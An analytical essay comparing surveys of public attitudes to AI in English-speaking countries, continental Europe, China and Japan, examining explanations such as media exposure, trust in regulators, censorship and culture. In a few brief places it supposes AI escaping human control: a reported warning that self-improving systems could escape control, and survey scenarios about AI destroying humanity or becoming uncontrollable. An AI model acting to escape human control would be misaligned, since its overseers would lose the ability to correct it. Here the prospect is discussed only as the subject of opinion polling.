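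Larger differences appeared when Public First asked whether people would let their own country fall behind others to make AI safer. About 53% in Britain and Canada would, compared with 43% in the United States and 42.6% in France. Language doesn't explain that grouping. Americans may be more reluctant because their country would be giving up its lead in AI, but that can't be the reason in France.

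Leaving out respondents who gave no opinion on the risk of destruction could change the comparison. In the United States, 63% saw at least a moderate risk, 22% saw little or no risk, and 15% were undecided. Without the undecided, the share who saw at least a moderate risk rises to 74% (63 ÷ 85).

For the country at 55%, the corrected figure depends on how many people there see little or no risk, a share that ranged from 22% to 33% across the six countries. If it was 33%, the corrected figure is 62.5% (55 ÷ 88), almost 12 points below the American one. If it was 22%, the corrected figure is 71% (55 ÷ 77), only about three points below. The 33% most likely belongs to Germany or Spain, where people are least likely to see a serious risk, so undecided answers probably do not explain the gap.

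### A wider gap on general sentiment

English-speaking and continental European countries differ much more in how people feel about AI overall. In August 2025 YouGov surveyed Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States alongside Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Only 25% to 28% of people in the English-speaking countries thought AI's benefits would outweigh its drawbacks, compared with 42% of Danes and 49% of Spaniards. YouGov also asked about AI's effect so far on 17 areas of life, and people in the English-speaking countries were generally more negative. On job security, for example, Britons who saw a negative effect outnumbered those who saw a positive one by 56 percentage points, while in Spain positive answers led by 10 points.

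The divide did not appear when YouGov asked workers about their current jobs. Between 67% and 80% in each country were not worried, and the English-speaking countries were spread across the ranking. The divide reappeared when the question was about future careers.

The pollster Mandate found a similar pattern among nearly 14,000 people in the United States, Britain and seven other European countries. According to Social Europe's *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets*, 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons said AI's effects on society were already negative, compared with 35% in continental Europe. The widest gap is in the Ipsos figures on nervousness, where Canada and Poland are 30 points apart.

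| Question | English-speaking countries | Continental Europe |
|---|---|---|
| AI products make me nervous (Ipsos, 2026) | 62% to 67% in Britain, the United States, Australia and Canada | 37% to 47% in Poland, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands |
| AI's effects on society are already negative (Mandate) | 46% in Britain, 50% in the United States | 35% overall |
| AI's drawbacks will outweigh its benefits (YouGov, 2025) | 31% to 36% | 14% to 27% |
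| Worried about AI's effect on my future career (YouGov, 2025) | 33% to 36% | 21% to 28% |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity (Public First, 2026) | 63% in the United States; 65% in Britain or Canada | 55% to 62% |

Italy is an exception to the language pattern. It tied with the United States for the highest level of concern in Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), and Tangermann took the results as a sign that deep concern about AI was not just American. A low score for nervousness also does not mean that people like AI. Ipsos found that most people in Germany use AI but do not trust it.

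Social Europe suggests that many continental Europeans haven't made up their minds. Between 41% and 45% of Mandate's respondents in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary gave a neutral answer or said they didn't know. Similarly, when YouGov (2025) asked Germans about AI's impact, 25% didn't know and 16% expected none.

That could account for the whole gap only if far fewer Americans were undecided. If 43% of continental Europeans have no firm view, the 35% who are negative make up 61% of those who do. Americans with a view would be equally negative if about 19% of all Americans were undecided, and more negative if the share was higher. It probably is, because in every country in YouGov's survey between 33% and 40% of people described their attitude to AI as neither positive nor negative. If a third of Americans were undecided, 75% of the rest would be negative, and the gap with continental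 Europe would be about 14 points, almost the same as before.

In YouGov's survey, leaving out the undecided widens the gap in negative views of AI between Spain and the two most negative countries, Britain and the United States, from about 17 points to about 25. Among all respondents, 37% of Spaniards felt positive about AI and 21% negative, while in Britain and the United States 25% felt positive and 38% to 39% negative. Among those who took a side, about 36% of Spaniards and 61% of Britons and Americans were negative.

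### Does exposure explain the gap?

In the surveys, the gap between language groups is narrowest on extinction, where the exposure explanation predicts it should be widest. Americans are 23 points more likely than Germans to say AI products make them nervous, but at most eight points more likely to see at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity.

Those two figures come from different pollsters and are about six months apart. YouGov's nine-country survey avoids that problem by asking the same people both kinds of question. Depending on the country, between 9% and 16% of respondents included robots or AI when picking the three most likely causes of human extinction from a list. The gap between English-speaking countries and the others can therefore be no more than seven points. Small percentages leave less room for differences, so ratios are a useful check. The highest national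 figure for extinction is 1.8 times the lowest, compared with 2.6 times for expecting more drawbacks than benefits.

YouGov's list is an imperfect measure of fear because respondents had to choose among causes. Between 53% and 65% of people in each country chose nuclear war, and someone who thinks AI is very dangerous might still rank three other causes above it. But this could happen in any of the nine countries. The list could hide a large language gap only if English speakers worried more than other people about the competing causes as well as about AI.

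In November 2026, Bitkom's *Deutsche wünschen sich mehr KI-Sicherheit* (2026) reported that nearly half of Germans feared AI could wipe out humanity and that 92% wanted an emergency off-switch for all AI systems. Yet a majority saw AI as more of an opportunity than a risk. Bitkom represents the German digital industry, so it has more reason to stress the optimism than to exaggerate the fear. In spring 2026, 45% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race. The questions and dates differ too much for a close comparison, but these results give no sign that the idea is unfamiliar to Germans.

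Supporters of the exposure explanation can reply that by September 2026 the debate was no longer confined to English. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic that month, had warned that AI systems able to improve themselves could escape human control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for slower development, as did Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, in her annual speech to the European Parliament. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* covers the same week's warnings in Britain. If French and German journalists reported all this as prominently as British ones did, Public First interviewed people when the difference in exposure was smallest.

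This is a reasonable objection to relying on the Public First poll alone, but it applies less well to YouGov's survey, which also found little difference between countries on extinction a year before those warnings. Pollsters could test the objection by repeating Public First's question in a month with less news about the subject. If the exposure explanation is right, worry should fade faster in countries where coverage drops off, and the gap between English-speaking and other countries should reopen.

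The data fit a weaker version of the explanation better. English-language media may make people more negative about AI in general without making them much more likely to expect human extinction. Social Europe describes AI as dominating British and American media and politics. Heavy coverage of lost jobs, fake images and the power of technology companies could give people reasons to dislike AI that have nothing to do with extinction.

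### Sharper tests

Comparing whole countries can't separate the effect of language from that of their other differences. Comparing Quebec with the rest of Canada works better, because most Quebecers speak French but share a federal government, a currency and a national economy with other Canadians. If English-language debate causes worry, French-speaking Quebecers should be less nervous about AI than other Canadians of the same age and education.

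No published poll appears to compare fear of AI catastrophe in Quebec with that in the rest of Canada, although Public First's Canadian sample may be large enough to allow it. Quebec has about 22% of Canada's population, so a sample of 2,000 should include about 440 people there. With random sampling, a difference of more than about five points between Quebec and the rest of Canada would be too large to attribute to chance. The result would still need careful interpretation, because Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known scientists warning about AI catastrophe, works in Montreal and speaks to the press in both French and English. If Quebecers were as worried as other Canadians, it could mean that exposure to the English-language debate does not matter, or that they had heard the same arguments in French.

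Pollsters could also compare Europeans who follow news in English with those who don't. Those who do are probably younger and better educated, and they may use AI more, so researchers would need to compare people of similar age, education and AI use. An experiment would be more reliable. Researchers could translate an article about extinction warnings into German, show it to a randomly chosen half of a German sample, and then ask everyone the same extinction question.

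Until someone runs such tests, knowledge of English can serve as a rough stand-in for exposure. Most Danes and Dutch people speak English well, so if the explanation is right, they should be more worried than Italians or Spaniards. The Netherlands offers some support, since its 47% for nervousness is the highest of the four continental countries in the table, though only two points above Italy's. Gallup's scientist also put the Netherlands near the top for worry, along with Canada and Britain. Denmark is evidence against the explanation, because in YouGov's survey only Spaniards were more likely than Danes to expect AI's benefits to outweigh its drawbacks.

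Age gives another rough test, since young Europeans tend to know more English than their parents and see more English-language material online. If that material spreads worry, the gap between language groups should be narrower among the young. In YouGov's survey, 40% to 49% of people aged 18 to 29 in English-speaking countries were worried about future careers, compared with 23% to 38% in the other five. Using the midpoint of each range, the gap is about 14 points among the young and 10 among all adults. This is the opposite of what the exposure explanation predicts, but it is weak evidence because worry about careers is very different from worry about extinction.

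The French results by age seem to fit the exposure explanation better, but they may have another cause. According to Levy, 55.3% of those aged 18 to 24 want a pause, more than in any other age group. Young Americans have also been more likely than older ones to fear that AI will end humanity, even though both groups get their news in English. Whatever makes young Americans more worried may do the same to young people in France.

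### Other explanations for the same gap

Trust in regulators, unlike language, could explain why the French see more risk of extinction from AI than Germans do. People who believe a competent authority is watching AI companies have less reason to expect disaster. Pew Research Center found that a median of 53% across 25 countries trusted the European Union to regulate AI. Within the EU, trust was highest in Germany and the Netherlands and lowest in France, Greece, Italy and Poland.

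Trust explains nervousness less well. Poles are among the least trusting and the Dutch among the most, but fewer Poles than Dutch people say AI makes them nervous. Trust also does not separate English-speaking countries from the rest, because Stanford HAI describes both North America and Europe as sceptical about government regulation of AI. Although nervousness is low in Europe, YouGov's *Where do Europeans stand on artificial intelligence* found that between 55% and 73% of people in each of seven EU countries considered effective regulation more important than encouraging development.

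Demand for a regulator does rise with general worry in at least one comparison. In Sacchi and Buzzelli's spring 2024 survey of 11 countries, support for an independent authority for generative AI was above 80% in Britain and about 60% in Italy. The survey was more than two years before Coxon's resignation, so British demand for oversight is not simply a reaction to the warnings of September 2026.

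One possible explanation is that AI has become a left-wing grievance in Britain and the United States. Mandate found that up to 57% of progressive voters there saw AI as harmful, while positive and neutral answers were more common among comparable voters in Hungary, Poland and Spain. Party politics seems to matter for worry about extinction too. YouGov found that the share of Americans concerned about AI ending humanity was 17 points higher among liberals than among conservatives. In the Public First poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's voters saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's.

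However, even if every American answered like a Trump voter (60%), the United States would still rank above the least worried of the six countries (55%). In France, support for a pause differs by only about seven points between the left-wing alliance Nouveau Front populaire (55.8%) and the far-right Rassemblement national (48.4%). Politics therefore explains the hostility to AI on the British and American left better than it explains national differences in worry about extinction.

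Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, an American think tank, told reporters that the Public First results fit a classic technology panic, in which people fear a technology before they have much experience of it. Spain's results seem to support this. It was the only one of the six countries where fewer than a third of adults rarely or never used AI, and its people were less likely than most to see a serious risk. Mandate also found that 65% of Spaniards used a chatbot every week, compared with 37% of Britons.

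Within France, the evidence on whether experience with AI reduces worry is mixed. YouGov's *Public adoption, sentiment, feelings and regulatory demands on AI* found that 32% of French men and 21% of French women used AI at least weekly in their personal lives. In the Public First poll, 50.3% of French men and 31% of French women refused to let France fall behind for the sake of safety. But the youngest French adults use AI the most, with only 4.8% never using it, and they also support a pause the most. People may also avoid AI because they already dislike it.

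News about AI companies and their effects on ordinary life may better explain general sentiment. Social Europe points out that most of Europe hasn't had the fights over data centres or the job losses that Americans associate with AI. In Mandate's survey, 63% of Americans said a data centre next door would be bad news, and the figures in European countries were between a third and a half as high. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* also suggests that distrust of institutions and a belief that the economy is "rigged for the rich and powerful" make Americans suspicious of who will benefit.

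Grievances about jobs and data centres would affect general sentiment more than belief in extinction, which is the pattern in the surveys. They explain this pattern better than exposure does, but they fit the United States better than the other English-speaking countries. Canada and Australia are not home to the leading AI companies, yet people there are slightly more nervous than Americans. For grievances to explain this, Canadians and Australians would need to have similar ones or to have picked up American ones through the news. The second possibility would also be exposure to English-language debate, but about jobs and power rather than extinction.

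## China: low worry, strong support for regulation

In the 2026 Ipsos survey, similar shares of people in China and Germany were nervous about AI (40% and 41%), but the share who were excited was more than twice as high in China (83% and 37%). In China, 85% said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 38% in the United States. The share of people in China who were nervous rose from 34% a year earlier, probably by more than chance alone would explain.

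Trust in AI is also very high. *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025) reports an online poll that the public relations company Edelman ran that October. In it, 87% of 1,000 people in mainland China trusted AI, compared with 39% in Germany, 36% in Britain and 32% in the United States. Edelman's *Insights for the Technology Sector* (2025), from a few months earlier, put trust at 72% in China and the same 32% in the United States, so the Chinese figure is less stable than the American one. Only 54% of Chinese respondents in the October poll said they embraced AI's growing use, fewer than trusted it.

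A habit of agreeing with survey statements probably inflates some of these numbers. In the Ipsos survey, 79% of Chinese respondents agreed that they don't always trust AI tools but use them anyway, and 52% agreed that they trust AI tools and so don't check their work. At least 31% must have agreed with both. In the October poll, Edelman asked whom people trusted to tell the truth about generative AI. Between 80% and 88% of Chinese respondents trusted each group they rated, including online influencers (84%) and AI researchers (87%). Americans' trust varied much more, from 27% for influencers to 71% for friends and family.

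This habit of agreeing can't explain all of the optimism, because Edelman also asked people to choose between opposing predictions. In China, 73% expected generative AI to lift people out of poverty rather than force them into it, compared with 33% in the United States. The habit also can't explain the low level of worry. People who tend to agree should also agree that AI makes them nervous, yet 58% of Ipsos's Chinese respondents disagreed.

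### A survey of students at two elite universities

The most detailed Chinese evidence on extinction comes from students. In April 2024, Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University, the country's two leading universities. They recruited through "Treehole" forums, which only current students can enter, and paid each participant 3 to 20 yuan (about $0.42 to $2.80). About 60% of the participants were men. Neither university publishes its gender balance, but Corvino and Li estimated that this share was close to the true one and did not weight the answers. Students chose whether to take part, so this was not a probability sample even of the two universities.

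Corvino and Li translated many of their questions from American polls, which makes a rough comparison possible.

| Question | Tsinghua and Peking students, 2024 | US adults, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more good than harm | 80% agree, 7% disagree | 31% expect more harm than good (Rethink Priorities) |
| AI could threaten the human race | 17% agree, 64% disagree | 44% think extinction somewhat or very likely (YouGov) |
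| AI will one day be more intelligent than people | 50% agree, 33% disagree | 67% think it at least moderately likely (Rethink Priorities) |
| Pause large AI systems for six months | 35% for, 43% against | 51% for, 25% against (Rethink Priorities) |
| The government should regulate AI | 85% for, 6% against | 70% for, 21% against (Rethink Priorities) |
| Worry about AI's effects in daily life | 31% worried, 49% not very worried | 72% worry little or not at all (Rethink Priorities) |

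The extinction question is the hardest to compare. Corvino and Li's English version asks how worried people are that AI "could eventually pose a threat to the human race". But they report the answers as agreement or disagreement that AI could be an extinction-level threat, and compare them with answers to YouGov's question about how likely extinction is. Many people think something possible without thinking it likely. If the students took the question to be about possibility, it is striking that 64% rejected a much weaker claim than the one 44% of Americans accepted.

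Some of the students may have rejected the extinction threat because they doubt that AI will ever become capable enough to pose it. A third disagreed that AI would one day be more intelligent than humans. Tsinghua students, who reported knowing more about AI, were less likely than Peking students to expect AI to surpass humans. But even if everyone in that third also rejected the extinction threat, they would make up only about half of the students who did, so at least 31% of the whole sample rejected the threat without denying that AI could become smarter than people.

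Students also ranked the most likely causes of human extinction, and AI that does not share human goals came last, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. American adults also put AI last when Rethink Priorities asked them almost the same question, so this result does little to distinguish China from the United States. When Corvino and Li asked students which risks from AI concerned them most, existential risk came third overall, after surveillance and misinformation, and second when only first choices were counted. The two rankings are compatible because people can worry about extinction even if they don't expect it.

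Despite their optimism, the elite Chinese students appear more worried than Americans about how AI will affect their daily lives. Corvino and Li took this question word for word from Rethink Priorities, so it should be one of the fairer comparisons, although 20% of the students gave a neutral or uncertain answer. Overall, 31% of the students were worried, or 39% of those who took a side. At most 28% of Americans were worried, because 72% worried little or not at all.

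Readers of an online summary of the survey asked how comparable its results were with Western ones, and whether Corvino and Li had translated existing questions or written their own. Corvino replied that they had translated many existing questions directly and that other surveys in China had also found low concern, but acknowledged that there was far less data from China. One reader was surprised, having gathered from articles and social media that Chinese academics worried more than Americans about extinction. Corvino answered that the views of the Communist Party and of Chinese citizens need not be closely related.

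Besides the translation problem, the American polls were a year older and covered adults of all ages, whereas these students were young and exceptionally well educated. Comparing them with young Americans would probably widen the gap on extinction, because in YouGov's 2023 poll people under 30 were twice as likely as those over 65 to be concerned about AI ending humanity. Corvino and Li warn against treating the results as the views of Chinese people in general.

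### Regulation without much worry

Support for regulation in China does not depend on fear of AI. In the Corvino and Li survey, 80% of students expected AI to do more good than harm and 85% wanted the government to regulate it, so at least 65% held both views. The Center for Long-Term Artificial Intelligence, a Beijing research organisation run by the scientist Zeng Yi, also surveyed a Chinese sample. Corvino and Li report that 91% supported making an ethics, safety and governance framework compulsory for every large AI model used in social services.

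In Western Europe, by contrast, demand for a regulator was higher in Britain, where people are more nervous about AI, than in Italy. Part of the Chinese result may come from trust in the state. In The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026), some Chinese parents said they let their children use AI toys and teaching tools because they believed the government would not allow harmful ones. Regulation is a reason for these parents not to worry, whereas worried Westerners may want regulation because there isn't enough of it.

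Students may also have known which answer the government would prefer. China began regulating AI in 2021, and its leaders favour both regulation and cooperation with the United States. In the student survey, 61% disagreed that AI would be developed safely without such cooperation. Corvino and Li acknowledge that political pressure could have affected both results. But support for regulation was almost as high in one American poll, at 82%, so political pressure isn't needed to explain a large majority.

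### Loss of control and extinction among the wider public

No published poll of a representative sample of Chinese adults appears to have included a question about extinction or loss of control. The closest substitute is the Center for Long-Term Artificial Intelligence's question about the March 2023 open letter. About 27% supported pausing the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, for at least six months. Another 6% supported a six-month pause on all research into large models. If nobody chose both answers, a third wanted some kind of pause, close to the 35% among students a year later.

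A small academic comparison with Germany, *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024), does include questions about destruction and loss of control. In it, 60 people from China and 52 from Germany rated 71 things AI might do within ten years for likelihood, risk, usefulness and how good or bad they were overall. The researchers converted the ratings to scales from −100 to +100. On the good-or-bad scale, the average was +20 among Chinese participants and −12 among Germans.

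| In ten years, AI... | Likelihood, China | Likelihood, Germany |
|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −19 | −54 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −37 | 0 |
| considers humans as a threat | −23 | −41 |

Chinese participants thought AI was less unlikely to destroy humanity than Germans did, but more unlikely to escape human control. Chance is a simpler explanation for this pattern than a belief that people will use AI to destroy each other. Each participant saw only 15 of the 71 scenarios, so about 12 people in each country rated any one of them. Individual likelihood ratings had a standard deviation of a little over 60 points. The margin of error for the difference between the two countries on a single scenario is therefore about 50 points, which is larger than all three gaps in the table.

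The averages across all 71 scenarios are much more reliable than those for individual scenarios, but they too come from an unusual sample. Brauner and colleagues recruited participants through friends, colleagues and relatives, who passed the survey on, and a Chinese graduate student helped distribute it. Most participants had a degree, and women made up about 70% of the Chinese group but 40% of the German one.

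Brauner and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison by Sindermann and colleagues, in which Chinese participants accepted AI more readily than Germans did but did not clearly differ from them in fear. The Ipsos figures show a similar pattern. Chinese people seem to differ from Germans more in their enthusiasm for AI than in their fear of it, but they are both more enthusiastic and less fearful than Americans or Canadians.

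### Optimism after decades of growth

Chinese people may mean what they tell pollsters. Many have gone from poverty to smartphones, high-speed trains and mobile payments within a lifetime, so they have good reason to expect further benefits from the next technology. The New York Times quotes the technology writer Afra Wang, whose grandmother once walked five hours to buy a clock and now shops on a phone while delivery drones fly over her flat. Chinese companies have also built AI into maps, shopping apps and medical services, and most leading Chinese models are free to use.

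Several survey results fit this account. Among Chinese respondents with jobs, 90% told Ipsos that AI tools had saved them time at work in the past year, compared with 49% in the United States. Trust in AI also hardly varies with age in China. Edelman found it at 88% among people aged 18 to 34 and 86% among those 55 and over, while in Britain the figures were 59% and 18%. If growth explains Chinese optimism, the people who saw the most of it should still trust technology, and they apparently do. However, older people who answer online surveys are probably more comfortable with technology than others their age.

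Excitement about AI in China rose slightly between spring 2025 and spring 2026, from 80% to 83%, while optimism about the future in general fell. In Edelman's 2026 survey, the share of Chinese respondents who thought the next generation would be better off fell by 13 points in a year, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. India had the same drop, and no country had a larger one. People may see AI as a way out of economic trouble, or their experience of using it may matter more to them than their expectations for the country.

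Sincere optimism about living standards explains excitement about AI better than it explains the students' views on extinction. Someone whose family became rich through technology has learned that new machines can improve life, but has learned little about whether an AI system more capable than people would stay under control.

### Fear of missing the last bus

Zilan Qian, writing in Asterisk in 2026, argues that much of what polls record as enthusiasm for AI is fear of falling behind. Qian traces this fear to the late 1990s, when the Chinese government restructured state industry. By the end of 1999, more than 24 million state workers had lost their jobs, with the worst losses in the northeast. Meanwhile, the economy of the Pearl River Delta, near Hong Kong, grew almost eightfold between 1991 and 2001. Qian says people concluded that nobody could stop economic change and that those who failed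 to keep up had only themselves to blame.

The anthropologist Xiang Biao calls this a "last bus" mentality, in which people rush for each new opportunity because they fear there won't be another. Qian sees it in the rush to learn English around 2000 and programming in the late 2010s. In 2023 more than 250,000 people paid for basic courses on AI, and in 2026 thousands queued outside technology companies' offices to have engineers install an AI agent called OpenClaw for them. Survey questions about benefits and trust would not reveal this fear, because a person who felt it could truthfully say that AI is beneficial, trust it and use it every day, while feeling that they had no real choice.

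The best support for Qian comes from an Edelman question about whether people felt that generative AI was "being forced upon me whether I want it or not". Among Chinese respondents who trusted AI, 85% agreed, compared with 44% to 49% of those who trusted it in Brazil, Germany, Britain and the United States. Since 87% of the Chinese sample trusted AI, about 74% of all Chinese respondents both trusted it and felt it was being forced on them (0.85 × 0.87). A tendency to agree with survey statements may explain part of this result.

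Ipsos found that 52% of Chinese respondents thought AI was likely to replace their current job within five years, up from 43% in 2025 and about twice the American figure of 25%. In the same survey, 71% expected AI to make their job better. If everyone answered both questions, at least 23% gave both answers. They may be hoping for a better job, or may have decided to make the best of a change they cannot stop.

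Other results are harder to reconcile with hidden fear. When Edelman made people choose whether they would gain from generative AI or be "left behind", only 26% in China chose "left behind", compared with 54% in the United States. Qian could answer that people run for the last bus because they expect to catch it. But most Chinese respondents told Ipsos that AI did not make them nervous, which fits Qian's argument only if they were unaware of their fear or unwilling to admit it.

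In the student survey, 43% opposed a worldwide AI pause and 35% supported one. Such a pause would not make China fall behind other countries, so people who support AI only because they fear losing a race should be fairly willing to accept it. The result therefore counts against fear of national decline as the main motive, but not against fear of falling behind classmates, who could keep using existing AI during a pause.

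Qian's argument about livelihoods may well explain part of the excitement and the rapid adoption, but it gives no particular reason why so few students took the threat of extinction seriously.

### Promotion and censorship

The Chinese state influences what people hear about AI and what they feel able to say about it. The New York Times describes a government plan from August 2025 for AI to reach more than 70% of Chinese society by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Censors have removed posts about crashes involving self-driving cars, and state media have likened worries about taxi drivers' jobs to the Luddite movement, in which English textile workers smashed machines in the early nineteenth century.

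Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, argues that public opposition is absent because of state control rather than public consent. When the Tsinghua law professor Lao Dongyan warned that the state was gaining too much power through data and a planned digital identity system, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account. China also has no independent trade unions or digital rights groups that could turn private worries into a public campaign. In the United States, such organisations regularly give journalists criticism to report. Wang notes that Chinese people can still discuss job losses and scams fairly openly, especially when they present the problem as one of responsible government.

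These examples concern surveillance, jobs, road safety and access to foreign AI tools, so they don't show that censors suppress talk of extinction. Most of the Chinese students surveyed did not see AI as a threat to humanity, but saying that it was would not have contradicted the government, since President Xi Jinping has warned that AI must not "spiral out of control". Still, people in China may hear much less about catastrophe than Americans do if newspapers and broadcasters mostly present AI as a source of growth.

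Information can change opinions on a related subject, China's social credit system, which rewards and punishes people according to official judgements of their trustworthiness. The system has considerable public support. *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (Kostka, 2022) reports an experiment with 750 college students in three regions. Students who learned how the government could use the system for repression supported it significantly less.

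The evidence on media and AI is weaker. In a national online survey of 738 Chinese people, those who watched more television or used the messaging app WeChat more saw greater benefits in AI, but those who read newspapers more saw smaller benefits. If official promotion were the main cause, newspaper readers should have been more positive too, since the state also controls newspapers. The survey also can't show whether media use shaped these views, because people who already like AI may seek out favourable coverage.

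### Detecting hidden opinions with list experiments

Preference falsification means misstating one's views because the true answer seems unsafe or unwelcome. Corvino and Li's survey had little protection against it. The questionnaire was anonymous, but students gave their WeChat IDs to receive payment and could have feared that someone would link their IDs to their answers. Corvino said the students they met seemed relaxed and mostly amused by the survey, but called this only an impression.

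Researchers can look for falsification with a list experiment, in which respondents never say what they think about the sensitive statement itself. Suppose that a pollster randomly divides 1,000 people into two groups of 500. One group sees three harmless statements, such as "I prefer tea to coffee", and each person reports only how many of them are true, not which ones. The other group sees the same three statements plus a fourth, "AI could one day wipe out humanity". Because the pollster formed the groups at random, any difference between their averages beyond chance should come from the fourth statement:

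share who agree = average count with four statements − average count with three statements

If the averages are 1.75 and 1.40, the difference is 0.35, so an estimated 35% of people agree that AI could wipe out humanity. If only 17% agree when the pollster asks them directly, about 18% of people are hiding their view.

The method protects people only if their count does not reveal their opinion about AI. Agreeing with all four statements would reveal it, so researchers choose harmless statements that few people would all accept or all reject. The answers to these statements also add random variation, which widens the margin of error. In this example it would be about 11 points, compared with about 3 points for a direct question to 500 people. Reducing it to 5 points would take more than 5,000 respondents.

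List experiments on Chinese politics have given very different results. In a June 2020 online survey, 94% of respondents said they supported Xi's leadership when asked directly, but the list experiment put support between 65% and 70%. The share who would not protest because they feared repression was 8% under direct questioning and almost 40% in the list experiment. Other researchers have found much less concealment. According to *Making the List*, a study of political trust, a list experiment in a face-to-face national survey in 2012 and 2013 raised measured distrust by only 4 points.

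No published list experiment appears to have asked about AI in China, so nobody knows how many people there hide nervousness about it. For nervousness in China to match the American level, 24% of Chinese respondents would have to be hiding it, about the same share as concealed their lack of support for Xi in the 2020 survey. Giving an opinion on AI products is surely much safer than giving one on the country's leader, so concealment alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

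Chinese respondents also voice more politically sensitive worries than this one. The students named surveillance as their greatest concern about AI, although the state is the main user of surveillance technology. In a Chinese survey of 6,152 people about facial recognition, reported by the news site Sixth Tone, respondents worried about leaks of their personal information. People willing to criticise surveillance in a questionnaire would probably also be willing to say that AI makes them nervous.

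Researchers would still need to be careful when comparing groups within China, such as heavy and light users of state media. Lü and Yang, who analysed surveys of political trust, found it hard to know in advance whether dishonest answers make such differences look larger or smaller than they are. A list experiment would also miss any effect of censorship on what people believe, because someone who has never heard an argument that AI could cause a catastrophe has no such fear to conceal from a survey. Researchers could measure that effect by repeating Kostka's experiment with arguments about extinction risk instead of facts about the social credit system.

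## Japan: does a robot-friendly culture explain low fear?

In a 2026 Ipsos survey, 31% of Japanese respondents said that AI products make them nervous, and 55% disagreed. The share who were nervous was lower than in China and every other country surveyed except Israel. Japan has a free press and competitive elections, so people there have little reason to hide their worries about AI from pollsters. The best-known explanation for the low figure is the robot-friendly culture thesis, which attributes it to Japanese religion and fiction.

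### The case for a robot-friendly culture

The religious half of the argument starts with Shinto, in which spirits called *kami* can inhabit mountains, trees and objects. In Japanese folk tales, old tools acquire spirits. Shrines and temples hold services for worn-out sewing needles, and a Buddhist temple east of Tokyo has held funerals for Sony's robot dog, Aibo. The roboticist Masahiro Mori argued in *The Buddha in the Robot* (English translation, 1981) that robots, like people, have the potential for enlightenment. In *Why Westerners Fear Robots and the Japanese Do Not* (2018), the technologist Joi Ito contrasted this outlook with the monotheistic belief that humans are special and entitled to rule over everything else. People who see no sharp line between themselves and things may have less reason to expect a revolt than people who think of machines as servants.

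The other half of the explanation concerns fiction. Osamu Tezuka's comic *Astro Boy*, which began in 1952, follows a robot boy with a conscience, and *Doraemon*, a comic that began in 1969, is about a robot cat who lives with a hapless schoolboy. By contrast, Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which gave Europe the word "robot", shows robots rising up and killing almost everyone.

Both halves of the argument depend on which examples one picks. In *Phoenix*, Tezuka also drew a future in which the computers that govern the last cities quarrel and wipe out humanity in a nuclear war. Mori is best known outside Japan for the "uncanny valley", his 1970 idea that robots become disturbing when they look almost human.

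Surveys are a better test, provided they measure more than fear. Someone can be unafraid of AI because they like it or because they never think about it. If a robot-friendly culture explains Japan's low fear, Japanese people should also like AI, feel familiar with it and be willing to let machines into close relationships. Older people, who read *Astro Boy* as children, should hold these attitudes at least as strongly as the young.

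### Is Japanese fear really low?

Telephone polling shows a pattern similar to the AI Monitor's, though less extreme. In Pew Research Center's 2025 survey, 28% of Japanese adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with a median of 34% across 25 countries and 50% in the United States. This is unusual for a rich country, as Lippert reports that concern was especially widespread in high-income countries in Pew's 2026 survey. In the Public First poll of 15 countries, Japan is also not among the five that Zhang and Johnson list as having the most negative views of AI's effect on society, all of which are Western.

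In Pew's survey, 55% of Japanese respondents gave the middle answer, that they were equally concerned and excited about AI. The survey that Google commissioned from Ipsos in autumn 2025 had no middle option, so people had to say whether they were mainly excited about AI's possibilities or mainly concerned about its risks. In Japan, 55% were mainly concerned, the same share as in Britain and above the average of 46%. Of the 21 countries, only the United States, Canada, France and Ireland had a higher share.

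The two surveys agree closely on Japan if half of the Japanese people in Pew's middle group lean towards concern. Adding half of the 55% to the 28% who were mainly concerned gives 55.5%, almost exactly the figure in the Google survey. The same calculation gives 69% for the United States, where the Google survey found 66%. The match is worse for Britain (62% against 55%), and the surveys reached people in different ways, so the close match for Japan may be partly luck. Still, a preference for middle answers seems to explain much of Japan's apparent calm in Pew's results.

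| Google survey by Ipsos, autumn 2025 | Japan | Britain | United States | 21-country average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly concerned about AI | 55% | 55% | 66% | 46% |
| "Scared" when thinking about AI in five years | 23% | 25% | 30% | 21% |
| Very or extremely excited about AI companions | 11% | 19% | 9% | 26% |
| Not excited at all about AI companions | 14% | 27% | 36% | 18% |
| AI users who sought advice on a personal or professional problem | 56% | 45% | 27% | 56% |
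| AI users who used it to save time on a task | 33% | 63% | 54% | 65% |

The Google survey also asked people to pick up to three emotions they felt about what AI will be like in five years. In Japan 23% chose "scared", slightly more than average. Translation makes such lists hard to compare. For example, 35% of Japanese respondents chose "excited" but only 4% of Germans did, probably more because of the German word used than because of German attitudes. But when people choose from a list instead of having to agree with a statement, Japanese fear looks ordinary.

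A reluctance to agree with statements explains more of Japan's low nervousness figure in the AI Monitor than neutral answers do. Stanford HAI (2026) found that Japan had some of the lowest rates of agreement in 2025 across eight Ipsos statements, which covered understanding, trust and excitement as well as nervousness. Excluding people who neither agreed nor disagreed leaves the gap about as wide, with 36% of Japanese respondents nervous, compared with 54% across the 32 countries.

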